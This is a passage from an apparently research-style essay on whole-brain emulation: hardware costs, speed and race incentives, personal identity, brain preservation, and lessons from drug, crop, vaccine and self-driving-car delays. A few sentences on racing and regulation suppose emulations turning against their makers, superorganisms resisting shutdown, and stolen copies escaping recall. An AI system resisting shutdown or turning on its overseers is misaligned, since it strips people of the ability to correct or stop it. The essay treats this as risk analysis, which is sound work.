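Using simpler neuron models would increase speed the most. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond. Binder's five-compartment neuron needs about 3,450. If the simpler model were good enough, the network would limit speed, probably to some tens of times human speed. The synapses would still fill as many chips, so a clock hour would cost about the same, but each subjective hour would be much cheaper.

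Binder's starting figure for the computation required could also be too low. If a faithful emulation needed 500 compartments per neuron, the same 20,000 chips would run it about 11 times slower than a brain. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human emulation ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Binder starts from about 10¹⁹, so there is more room for the figure to be too low than too high.

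Special-purpose chips could help, but memory would remain a problem. Intel's Hala Point, a computer designed to imitate networks of neurons, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Emulating a human brain would take about 75 of these machines for its neurons and more than 1,300 for its synapses. Memory has also improved more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues find that a supercomputer from 2024 has 42,400 times the processing power of one from 2004 but only 540 times the memory. Forecasts based on the price of processing alone may therefore exaggerate how quickly emulations will become affordable and how large a hardware overhang could be.

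A developer might avoid the problem by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, a method called distillation. Binder cites Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second could be enough to match the brain's abilities. Eight H100s could supply that for $16 an hour. If distillation worked this well, almost everything said above about cost would be wrong.

How well the network imitates the emulation would depend on the training data. Developers could learn a lot quickly by training the network on the spikes in each brain region, but much less if they had only the emulation's behaviour. Binder thinks it may be fairly cheap to imitate a few seconds of someone's responses but doubts that developers could capture how a person's beliefs and memories change over years. Recording ten years of one continuous life at five times human speed would take two years and cost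 about $700 million. It would also put someone through a decade of experience to produce training data.

In the roadmap's terms, the distilled copy would probably be a simulation, because it would match the person's behaviour without reproducing what caused it. An employer might not care about the difference, but people who had trusted the emulation because it was a copy of someone they knew would have much less reason to trust the distilled copy.

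AI might also find better algorithms. Event-driven updates and less precise numbers have already reduced Binder's estimate from 900,000 chips to 40,000 without any new hardware, so another large reduction would not be surprising. Memory may be harder to reduce. Binder estimates that describing each synapse takes about 100 bits, or two petabytes for a whole brain, which is the amount the central estimate already allows for. A better algorithm could need less only if much of the wiring is redundant. An AI good enough to find these reductions would also compete with emulations for the same chips. Binder estimates that 20,000 H100s could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

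### What an emulation would remember

People store memories largely in the strengths of their synapses, and those strengths keep changing. An emulation that reproduced the changes faithfully would forget names and misremember arguments just as the original person did. It would not have the perfect memory that people sometimes expect of a mind in software, and so would lack one large advantage over the original as a worker.

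A computer can perfectly keep a saved state of an emulation, including everything it knew at that moment, but the emulation can't look things up in it. To find out what the emulation knew last March, someone would have to start the March copy and ask it, and that copy would know nothing about what had happened since.

Saved states still have other uses. *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, a 2013 essay, suggests assuring one copy that an assumption is true and another that it is false, so that each can work through the consequences without being distracted by doubt. Researchers could also test a teaching method on one copy of a person and use an identical copy as the control. Storing a two-petabyte state would cost about $40,000 a month at typical cloud prices of $20 per terabyte, as much as running the emulation for an hour.

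An emulation could also keep a searchable record of everything it saw and heard, since all of it would arrive as data, and so find the exact words of an old conversation. A person with a body camera can do much the same, though either would have to stop to search and read. The record would not help an emulation notice that something was worth looking up. The emulation's operator could search the record too, and an employer might care more about that.

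Editing memories would go furthest beyond what people can do now, and would also be the hardest. Restoring a saved state erases everything learned since. To remove or insert a single memory, developers would have to know which of 170 trillion synapses to change, and they could copy a brain without finding that out. They might instead try to reduce forgetting throughout the brain. But Binder warns that an emulation with the wrong learning rules could enter states that no living brain can reach, with unpredictable effects. This would apply to deliberate changes as well as mistakes.

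All of this assumes that the emulation's synapses change as it learns. The synapses in the mouse cortex model and CerebroSim stay fixed, as in the fly model, so neither could form a lasting memory. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought there was too little evidence to set its rules for a whole brain.

The main obstacle to a capable emulation is limited knowledge of how the brain learns, not a lack of computing power. *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* describes a model of part of the brain, with more than a million neurons, that ran in real time on four graphics chips. It simulated five days of training in a reflex that steadies the eyes when a scene moves. But the model covers only one well-studied circuit, and researchers would need to know the learning rules for the rest of the brain before an emulation could do a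 job.

### Speed and the incentive to race

Speed matters to a race mainly because it determines what a developer can do with a lead. Salamon's example of a four-year lead looks very different at different speeds:

| Speed-up | Source of the figure | Subjective time in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/65 | Fudan simulation | About three weeks |
| 5 | Binder's estimate | 20 years |
| 30 | Binder's estimate with ten times as many chips | 120 years |
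| 1,000 | Typical emulation in *The Age of Em* | 4,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | Hanson's circuit arithmetic | 4 million years |

An emulation that ran slower than a biological brain would be a research tool. Its makers might compete for prestige, but they could hardly use it to overpower anyone.

If emulations ran at five times human speed, the advantage they gave would depend on how many could be run. Binder puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of that stock could run 20 emulations, which would do about as much thinking as 100 people who never slept. A rival could match that by hiring a few hundred staff. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to low enmity, because losing the race would be far better than a disaster, and even a team with a narrow lead could reasonably be careful.

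A government might pay for a few emulations running at 30 times human speed to work on weapons or codes. They would have over a century to think during a four-year lead, but they would still have to wait for experiments and factories that run at ordinary speed. The leader could plausibly finish whole fields of theoretical research before a rival had time to react only if its emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed or more. The fear of losing and the temptation to cut corners would then be intense. Reaching such speeds would take much more compact hardware than today's, or a far simpler way of running a brain.

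Emulations could become cheap without becoming very fast. If the price of memory falls 500-fold over 20 years and the arithmetic for simulating neurons gets cheaper at least as quickly, Binder's estimate of $40,000 an hour would fall to $80, or $16 for each subjective hour at five times human speed. Many employers would pay that, unless AI could do the same work for less. Speed would probably improve much less than cost, because messages would still take time to cross a large computer.

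If emulation arrives in the 2040s, a huge workforce that thinks a few times faster than people seems more likely than a handful of minds with thousands of years to plan. Shulman's economic reasons to race would still apply, because they depend mostly on cheap copies. The danger of a sudden takeover would be smaller, because a group of emulations that turned against its makers on a Friday evening would have had less than two weeks to think by Monday morning.

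## Whether delaying emulation costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the daily figure to argue that anyone who wants to delay superintelligent AI should count the people it might have saved. The same reasoning seems to apply to emulation. If emulation could rescue the dying, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million deaths that it could have prevented.

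Delaying emulation would lose lives only if an emulation of a dying person really is that person, all of the dying could get one, nothing else would have saved them first, and nobody could rescue them afterwards. Holding up research now might move the arrival of emulation from 2050 to 2051, which would matter to people who die in 2050. A faster schedule can't help anyone who dies this year unless someone preserves their brain.

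### Whether an emulation would be the same person

To save someone's life, an emulation has to be conscious and has to be that person. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that an emulation would be conscious by imagining that a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished silicon brain were not conscious, then either one tiny replacement must have switched consciousness off, or it must have faded while the person went on saying that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, though someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious would have to accept one of them. According to *Biostasis*, a roadmap for research on preserving and reviving people, some researchers think a conscious emulation's parts would have to affect one another as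 neurons do, which might require brain-like chips instead of ordinary computers.

A conscious emulation could still be somebody else. If someone killed you but spared a perfect twin with all your thoughts and memories, you would be dead. So similarity isn't enough for survival, and philosophers disagree about what else is needed. On biological views, the same living brain or body has to continue. On psychological views, the mind has to continue, with later memories, intentions and character growing out of earlier ones in the right way.

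Chalmers gives an argument for and an argument against the view that a person survives emulation. In the argument against, researchers scan a man called Dave without harming him and start an emulation, DigiDave. The biological Dave goes home to his friends and possessions, and most people would say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could change that. A scan that destroys the brain would then kill the patient and create a digital twin. One reply is that people survive as whoever continues them most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only if the biological Dave is gone. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to a different body, which seems odd.

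The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a better answer with a thought experiment in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, and both people wake up with the original's memories. They can't both be identical to the original, because they are two different people. Yet it would be strange to call this as bad as death, since the original would have survived if only one half had been transplanted. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity rather than identity, and the original is psychologically continuous with both people. On this view, emulation could be about as good as ordinary survival even if the emulation is not the same person. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best answer to the case of Dave, although it leaves open which of the two should keep Dave's property.

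The argument that people would survive uploading starts from gradual replacement. Suppose that 1 per cent of Dave's brain turns into silicon each month for 100 months. It is hard to name the month in which he died, and if he never did, he survives as a machine. The process could take hours instead of years, then seconds, and finally no time at all, which would make it the same as destructive uploading. The last step is the weakest, because a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time arguably remains the same ship, but a copy built from scratch does not. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they would survive the destructive kind too, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

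All the scanning methods now foreseen would destroy the brain. Gradual uploading would need something like tiny robots that attach to each neuron, learn to imitate it and then replace it, and nobody is close to building those.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 54 per cent said that someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would die, and 27.5 per cent said the person would survive. Doubts about machine consciousness probably don't fully explain this result, since only 27 per cent said that no future AI system would be conscious. Philosophers were more evenly split over the body-copying machine in the 2009 survey that Shulman cites. Chalmers reports that two-thirds of those with a psychological view of personal identity thought the traveller would survive, compared with 12 per cent of those with a biological view.

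The vote makes it hard to treat emulation as a proven way to save a life, though a vote can't settle the matter. If the pessimists are right, delaying emulation causes no deaths in this way, because the patients would die with or without the delay. Their families would lose only what Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, calls a "digital descendant" in her interview with the McGovern Institute.

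### Who could get one

If one emulation needs 20,000 H100 chips, as Binder estimates, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, equal to the number of people who die worldwide in 17 minutes. Scanning capacity would also be scarce, since by Binder's figures, scanning one brain would occupy thousands of microscopes for a year.

However, a year's delay could lose many more people than the few whom developers could have emulated in the first year. Suppose capacity would grow from 1,000 people in the first year to 10,000 in the second, 100,000 in the third, and a million in every year after that. If the delay pushes this whole schedule back by a year, the losses are 1,000 people in the first year, 9,000 in the second, 90,000 in the third and 900,000 in the fourth, or a million in all.

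But capacity might depend mainly on the price of chips, which would keep falling during the delay. Developers could then emulate 10,000 people in the second year whether or not anyone had emulated the first 1,000, and the delay would result in 1,000 deaths. The truth is probably in between, because developers would also have to build microscopes and train staff after a breakthrough. A breakthrough that came after hardware was already cheap would be dangerous for the reasons Eckersley and Sandberg give, but it would also let developers emulate dying people faster.

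Some people could never benefit, because accidents can destroy a brain and dementia may erase much of what an emulation would copy, long before the patient dies. Others would refuse to be emulated. In the 2020 survey, 45 per cent of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41 per cent said they would not. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that she is her body as much as her thoughts, and that a life as thoughts on a computer would not be meaningful.

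### Whether medicine would get there first

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on emulation, because he expects superintelligent AI to cure diseases and reverse ageing in the bodies people already have. At the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, people could expect to live around another 1,400 years. Treating the body would also avoid doubts about whether an emulation is the same person as the patient, because the patient would keep the same brain.

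At that death rate, between five and six million out of eight billion people would still die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom mentions that uploaded people could keep backup copies, which would protect them from accidents as well. But someone who wanted to stay biological could make a backup only with a scanner that left the brain intact.

The effect of a delay on how many people die depends heavily on whether advanced AI comes before emulation. Binder's and Schons's forecasts suggest that AI will match human thinking well before anyone emulates a person. If that happens and AI goes well, it may already have saved most of the people whom emulation could have helped. By Binder's estimate, AI might also develop emulation in little more than a year, so an earlier slowdown by human researchers would hardly change when emulation arrives. If AI goes badly enough,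 it may leave nobody alive to emulate.

Delaying emulation would therefore lead to the most deaths if AI progress stalls, if governments halt it, or if AI proves much less useful in medicine than Bostrom hopes. The last is quite possible, because even an effective treatment for ageing might need years of trials to show that patients stayed young.

### Whether the dead are beyond reach

The simple argument also assumes that anyone who dies before emulation arrives can never be brought back. Brain preservation, which means fixing or freezing a brain at death in the hope of later revival or emulation, might make that assumption false.

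The best-tested way to preserve a brain is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which Aurelia Song and Greg Fahy developed in 2015. Technicians pump aldehydes, chemicals such as formaldehyde, through the brain's blood vessels. The aldehydes bind the proteins in place and stop decay, which leaves time to add an antifreeze slowly. The brain can then be kept cold for a very long time without damage from ice crystals. Traditional cryonics leaves out the aldehydes, and the antifreeze draws so much water out of the brain that the tissue shrivels.

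In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song (2026) describes how the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth spent three days watching the preservation of a rabbit and a pig. Hayworth sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers and imaged randomly chosen pieces of the brains. He and a second judge could trace neurons through the images, and his foundation awarded its prizes for both animals. Song says the method also keeps nearly all the brain's proteins, fats and genetic material. It stops all electrical activity, but that may not matter for memory. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until this activity stops, and the patients still have their memories when they wake.

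The rabbit and pig were under anaesthetic, with their hearts still beating, when the procedure began. The law doesn't allow this with people, so technicians have to wait until a patient is legally dead. By then the brain's smallest vessels are starting to swell and clot. Based on experiments on rats, Song puts the limit at about 12 minutes after the blood stops flowing. Song has since completed the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes. The human brain that Song has preserved best came from a man who had been dead for about 90 minutes, and Hayworth did not think its connections could be traced.

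Song's company, Nectome, therefore wants clients who use medical aid in dying, in which a terminally ill person takes prescribed lethal drugs at a planned time. Harms, a cryonics supporter who bought two preservations, points out in an account titled *Nectome* that the pigs were young and healthy and had not taken these drugs, which can take hours to work. Harms expects many early clients to lose significant parts of their brains while the company learns.

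### What is on sale

Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reported in May that Nectome was preparing to offer the procedure to terminally ill people. The full price is $250,000, though early buyers could pay as little as $20,000. The company plans to store its clients at about −30°C, and Harms estimates that an ordinary industrial freezer could do this for $100 per person a year. Storing a scan of the same brain on cloud servers would cost thousands of times as much.

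Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit, offers chemical fixation and refrigerated storage of a brain for $45,000, or $100,000 with the whole body (*Services*). Sparks thinks a brain's structure may survive well enough for 24 to 48 hours after death, especially in a cool body, but warns that the science is not established. Alcor, the Cryonics Institute and Tomorrow.bio offer cryopreservation at much lower temperatures.

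*Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes a less than ideal case of traditional cryopreservation. The man was short of oxygen for two days before death, and his preservation began three hours after it. His brain tissue was severely shrunken, but researchers could still find synapses and some intact-looking membranes. This is much weaker evidence than Hayworth asked for, because finding a synapse does not show which neurons it belonged to. Nobody knows whether a future scientist could work that out from the damaged tissue.

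### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 33 specialised in how the brain stores memories, and the rest had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. One question described a detailed map of an animal's preserved brain, together with recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. Respondents estimated the probability that someone could in theory use these to build an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers also had recordings from the same animal.

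The participants disagreed more sharply than those medians suggest. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, the median was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. The memory specialists gave a median of 30 per cent and the others 50, a difference that could be due to chance. About 70 per cent of the participants agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its connections and their strengths, which preservation keeps best. Many of them evidently doubt that a static record of those connections would be enough to decode the memories.

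Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the others responded to the invitation, and two of the three authors work in the preservation field. A more important limitation is that the survey assumed a technically perfect procedure. The 40 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for a real patient, who might die at night, far from a technician. When MIT ended a contract with Nectome in 2018, it said that neuroscientists could not yet tell whether any method preserves what memory and the mind depend on, according to Fortune's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (2018). The survey suggests that they still cannot.

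*According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, 2026) describes a follow-up survey of 334 US doctors. Tomorrow.bio advertises the result as showing a "relevant chance" of revival. Most doctors have no special knowledge of how memory works, so their answers are probably better evidence of whether they would cooperate than of whether revival would work. epocrates quotes Zeleznikow-Johnston as saying that doctors who regularly sit with dying patients tend to be more receptive.

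### Waiting instead of dying

The emulation methods now foreseen also begin by fixing a dead brain. If technicians could fix someone's brain well enough to scan in 2050, they could have fixed and stored it in 2049. A year's delay would then only make that person wait, provided that fixation keeps what makes someone the person they are. If fixation destroys it, emulation by these methods would not have saved them anyway. People who die before anyone can record a whole brain in action would lose the extra chance that such recordings might give, but speeding up the rest of the technology wouldn't help them.

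In practice, delay could still cost many lives, because hardly anyone chooses preservation. Harms says that Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have each preserved about 250 people in roughly 50 years, and that the world total is almost certainly below 50 people a year. That is fewer than one in a million deaths. Many people who would pay for a working emulation won't pay to store a brain that may never be revived. A successful emulation would probably persuade them to choose preservation, but it would come too late for those who died during the delay.

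Storage is also risky over long periods. The median neuroscientist in the survey expected the first human emulation around 2125, and a storage company might fail or lose power long before then. If each stored brain had a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any year, a year's delay would mean losing about five of the 500 people stored at Alcor and the Cryonics Institute.

### The deaths that a year's delay would cause

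| Would an emulation be the same person? | What else could save the dying? | Deaths from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| No | Makes no difference | None |
| Yes | Medicine that stops ageing before emulation arrives | At most some of the five to six million a year who would still die |
| Yes | Preservation, if it works and nearly everyone uses it | Brains lost in storage |
| Yes | Preservation, if it works but hardly anyone uses it | Nearly everyone who would have chosen emulation and could have got it |
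| Yes | Nothing, because fixed brains keep the person for only a short time | Everyone who would have chosen emulation and could have got it |
| Yes | Nothing, because fixing a brain destroys the person | None, unless developers find another way to scan |

Even the fourth and fifth rows reach 62 million only if everyone who dies would have wanted an emulation and could have got one in time. Someone who takes these doubts seriously might still arrive at a large number. If there is a 30 per cent chance that emulation is survival and a 30 per cent chance that medicine does not find a way to prevent these deaths first, and if 10 per cent of the dying would eventually get an emulation, then each year of delay means about 560,000 expected deaths (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 62 million). These percentages are only illustrative, and someone with a firmly biological view of identity would put the total close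 to zero.

The calculation also assumes that people will keep ignoring preservation. Ten per cent of the people who die each year is 6.2 million. Preserving all 6.2 million at Sparks's current price would cost about $280 billion a year. If the method works, this would remove most of the deaths from the total, even if emulation arrived no sooner.

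## What safety delays have cost in medicine, crops and cars

Nobody can yet check an estimate of how many deaths a delay to emulation would cause, because the technology doesn't exist. But researchers have made similar estimates for new drugs, a vitamin-enriched rice, COVID-19 vaccines and self-driving cars, and later events have tested some of the assumptions behind them.

### Drug approval

Thalidomide is the standard example in arguments for waiting. Around 1960, doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave this sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it left thousands of babies with missing or shortened limbs. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove their drugs were effective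 as well as safe.

By the mid-1970s critics were blaming the FDA for a "drug lag". The agency had approved about 50 innovative drugs a year in the late 1950s but only 17 a year in the late 1960s. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law and concluded that consumers had lost substantially more from the slowdown than they had gained from safer and more effective drugs. His conclusion assumes that the law caused the slowdown, but the law may explain only part of it. A simple count of new drugs also includes useless ones, which the law was meant to get rid of, so a drop in the count overstates the loss to patients if some of the missing drugs were useless.

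A later reform is easier to study. Since 1992, under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, companies have paid the FDA fees and the agency has had to review their drugs faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) set out to measure the effect in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, and point out that the FDA demands strict evidence from companies but there is no agreed way to evaluate the agency itself. Philipson and Sun, two of the same economists, put the benefit of faster reviews at $18–31 billion and the cost of less safe drugs at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, the benefit equals 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and the lower figure for the cost equals 56,000.

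The lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds the highest estimate of the cost by only $1.4 billion. Because the benefit is a "social surplus", which includes the companies' extra profits, patients could have been worse off overall in that worst case. The middle of the range seems to favor speed much more strongly.

The fees, which Congress has kept renewing, let the FDA hire more reviewers, so it could review applications faster without requiring less evidence. That is encouraging for anyone who wants emulation developed both quickly and carefully, but it is poor evidence about what happens when developers skip tests.

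### Golden Rice

Golden Rice has two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that a shortage of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers had made a prototype in 1999, but no country had approved the rice by the time of the study. Its supporters blamed strict rules for genetically modified crops and campaigns by groups such as Greenpeace.

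Wesseler and Zilberman estimated the harm to India from the delay of Golden Rice between 2002 and 2012. An earlier study had estimated that India lost 2.3 million disability-adjusted life years annually to vitamin A deficiency. Each is a year of life lost to early death, or an equivalent amount of illness or disability. In that study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would prevent the loss of about 204,000 a year, or 9 per cent. Over ten years, the delay therefore led to the loss of about two million, or 1.4 million after discounting later years at 3 per cent. Wesseler and Zilberman call these "life years lost", but the figure includes blindness and illness as well as deaths.

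They also calculated how much harm the Indian government would have had to fear from the rice to justify waiting. Valuing each year of healthy life at $500, they estimated that approval in 2002 would have brought net benefits of $2.76 billion. They assumed that officials saw an even chance that the fears were groundless and expected to find out in about ten years. The option of waiting, and approving the rice only if it proved harmless, was then worth about $1.07 billion, which is half of $2.76 billion, discounted for the delay. Waiting was the better choice only if the feared harm was at least the difference, $1.70 billion, or $199 million a year over ten years.

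Wesseler and Zilberman treat this sum as a measure of the opposition's power. But they inferred it from the delay, so it measures that power only if the opposition caused the delay.

Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, argue that the main cause was the rice itself, which wasn't ready regardless of what Greenpeace did. The first seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in January 2001, but they were a type of rice more common in the United States, so breeders had to cross the new trait into varieties that grow well in Asia. More than 14 years later, their best plants still produced less grain than otherwise identical rice without the trait.

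Vitamin A deficiency was also falling without Golden Rice. The share of Filipino children affected fell from 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008, while the country was running programmes of supplements, nutrition education and fortified foods. Researchers had also tested Golden Rice only on well-nourished people. In one trial that Wesseler and Zilberman cite, reported in a paper that a journal retracted in 2015 because of ethical breaches, the children ate balanced meals with plenty of fat. The body needs fat to absorb beta-carotene, and the poorest children eat little fat.

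Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply to critics in *Golden Rice* that they took the 2002 date from the expectations of experienced breeders and genetic engineers, and that regulation slowed the breeding itself. The genes can land in different places in a plant's DNA, and some places work better than others. Regulators approve each insertion separately, which made it very expensive to develop many in parallel. They add that other remedies have not ended vitamin A deficiency in South Asia, and that domestic opposition has kept India from even considering the crop.

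Both accounts are probably partly right. The low yields were a biological problem, but looser rules might have let breeders solve it sooner. By Wesseler and Zilberman's figures, India lost 204,000 years of healthy life for each year of delay. If regulation caused only three of the ten years of delay, it was responsible for about 600,000 of the two million years lost.

The argument about when Golden Rice was ready has continued. In WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), Stone and Glover call it "silly" to say the rice was basically ready in 2002. As late as 2017, the institute breeding the rice said it still had to develop suitable varieties, get them approved and show they improved people's vitamin A levels. Stone and Glover had also surveyed and interviewed more than 115 Filipino rice farmers, and thought some forecasts of the health benefits were based on flawed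 assumptions about how willing farmers would be to plant the rice.

The Philippines issued a permit for commercial growing of the rice in July 2021. A court revoked it in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute in charge of the crop. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about its environmental effects. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025. If the rice works, the law is much more clearly responsible for the delay since 2024 than for the delay in the decade that Wesseler and Zilberman studied.

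### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it to thousands of people, giving thousands of others a placebo, and waiting to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial they infect the volunteers on purpose, so they need fewer people and less time. In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* to replace the final stage of testing for COVID-19 vaccines with challenge trials. They thought this might save many months.

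Quartz's *Will challenge trials give us a coronavirus vaccine faster* estimates that such trials would save at least four months. Eyal told Quartz that an ordinary trial might never finish if lockdowns kept infections low. Researchers had abandoned trials of Ebola vaccines in Liberia and Sierra Leone because too few people were catching the disease.

The possible benefit was very large compared with the risk. If a vaccine would prevent 1,000 deaths a day, delaying it by four months would result in about 120,000 preventable deaths. If 200 young volunteers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, there would be a 2 per cent chance that the trial killed anyone. These numbers are illustrative, but only very different ones would reverse the comparison.

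Eyal and colleagues argue that volunteers could consent to the risks. In early 2020 nobody could tell them much about those risks, because doctors had known the disease for only a few months and had no proven treatment. That doesn't seem a good enough reason to turn volunteers away, since an adult can knowingly accept an uncertain risk. But a small trial in healthy young adults reveals little about rare side effects or how well a vaccine protects the old, so licensing a vaccine on that basis would pass some of the risk to millions of people who had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

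The ordinary trials were fast because the virus was spreading so widely. The final-stage trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine started in late July 2020 and had its first results in early November, so a challenge trial couldn't have saved four months. Before a challenge trial, scientists also have to grow the virus, test it in animals, have it certified for use in people and find the right dose. British researchers infected their first volunteers in March 2021, when mass vaccination was already under way. Challenge trials could probably have saved lives only if that preparation had begun almost at once, or if infections had stayed low.

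### Self-driving cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, asked how safe self-driving cars should be before regulators allow them on the road. They simulated road deaths in hundreds of possible futures under policies that allowed the cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than human drivers. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that the 10 per cent policy saved more lives than the others in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in all conditions in the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* puts the possible saving at hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

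About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. If self-driving cars had replaced every human driver overnight and had stayed 10 per cent safer than those drivers for 30 years, they would have saved about 106,000 people. An estimate several times higher depends on the cars becoming much safer after they go on sale and on large numbers of people using them. Both are plausible, but road statistics can't confirm these assumptions about engineering and public taste.

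An early crash could also set self-driving cars back, so haste can kill people both in the crash itself and by delaying safer cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended its tests. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis the following year. A rival, Waymo, kept going and now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities.

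### Whose deaths get noticed

Tens of thousands of Americans die in car crashes every year. The Drive's *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Will Cost Lives, Researchers Argue* notes that none of those crashes gets nearly as much attention as a minor bump involving a self-driving car.

Drug regulators have a reason to be slower than they should be, even if they care about patients. An official who approves a dangerous drug may lose their career, but one who holds up a good drug may never hear a complaint, because the harm from delay is harder to trace. Parents of children injured by thalidomide could find out what had caused the injury and whom to blame. When a patient dies while a useful drug is still under review, the death certificate lists the disease as the cause. A statistician may be able to estimate how many patients an earlier approval would have saved, but nobody can say which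 ones.

Wesseler and Zilberman's model suggests that officials also delay because they can't undo the damage from approving a harmful crop, whereas if they wait they may learn that the fears were groundless. In the model, a dollar of feared harm therefore counts the same as $1.63 of known cost if officials expect to learn the truth in ten years, and $1.89 if they expect to learn it in two. Opponents gain most by raising new doubts shortly before a decision, whether or not the doubts are justified.

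These are good reasons to estimate the deaths from delay rather than wait for someone to notice them, but they don't support any particular estimate, as the argument over Golden Rice shows.

People harmed by delay can sometimes draw public attention to it. In 1988 people with AIDS protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency did speed up access. The same could happen with emulation. No one can now identify a particular person who will die for lack of it, but after the first success, any dying patient who couldn't get a scan would be an obvious victim, with relatives and perhaps a lawyer to speak for them. Public pressure to hurry would then be strongest when developers most needed time for testing.

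### Where emulation differs

The harm from all these products was limited because someone could stop their use. Thalidomide's victims had to live with their injuries, but there were few new victims once doctors stopped prescribing the drug to pregnant women. A Philippine court could tell farmers to stop growing Golden Rice, and California could order Cruise's taxis off the road. If regulators approve a product like these too early, they can withdraw it, and the total harm is roughly what it did in the meantime.

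A failed emulation scan kills one volunteer, as a challenge trial might, and there is a good case for letting a dying patient who understands the odds attempt it. The brain-damaged emulations that Sandberg worries about are harder to compare with a medical trial. Their makers could not withdraw them as they would a drug, because the emulations would themselves be the patients.

The most feared dangers of a race are even less like the other cases. A thief who copied one emulation could run it anywhere, and one of Shulman's superorganisms would presumably resist being shut down. No regulator could recall either, and the harm could reach everyone alive and all future generations. Wesseler and Zilberman treated the feared harm from Golden Rice as irreversible to be cautious. That assumption is doubtful for a crop that farmers can stop planting, but it fits a stolen emulation well. The reasoning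 that makes opposition to Golden Rice look so expensive could therefore justify a long wait for emulation, if the danger is real.

The comparison with cars and drugs is more reassuring if the breakthrough comes early, while the hardware is still expensive. If running one emulation takes 20,000 expensive chips, as Binder estimates, few thieves could use a stolen copy, and the operator could stop the original by cutting the power. The first emulations might then be about as easy to take out of service as a fleet of taxis, leaving aside how this would affect the emulations. This would no longer be true once emulations could run on cheap hardware that anyone could buy.

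The other estimates also had much better data. Wesseler and Zilberman had a detailed study of vitamin A deficiency in India, Kalra and Groves knew how many people died on the roads, and Philipson and colleagues studied drugs that were already on sale. An estimate for emulation has to start with a guess about whether it would save anyone. It also needs a date on which emulation would have been ready, and the experience with Golden Rice suggests that experts can get such dates badly wrong. Suppose that human emulation finally works in 2090, and someone blames regulators for every death since 2050, around when optimists had expected it. At the illustrative rate of 560,000 deaths a year, that would mean blaming them for 22 million deaths, even if the neuroscience had simply taken that long.

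## How to weigh deaths during a delay against the risk of disaster

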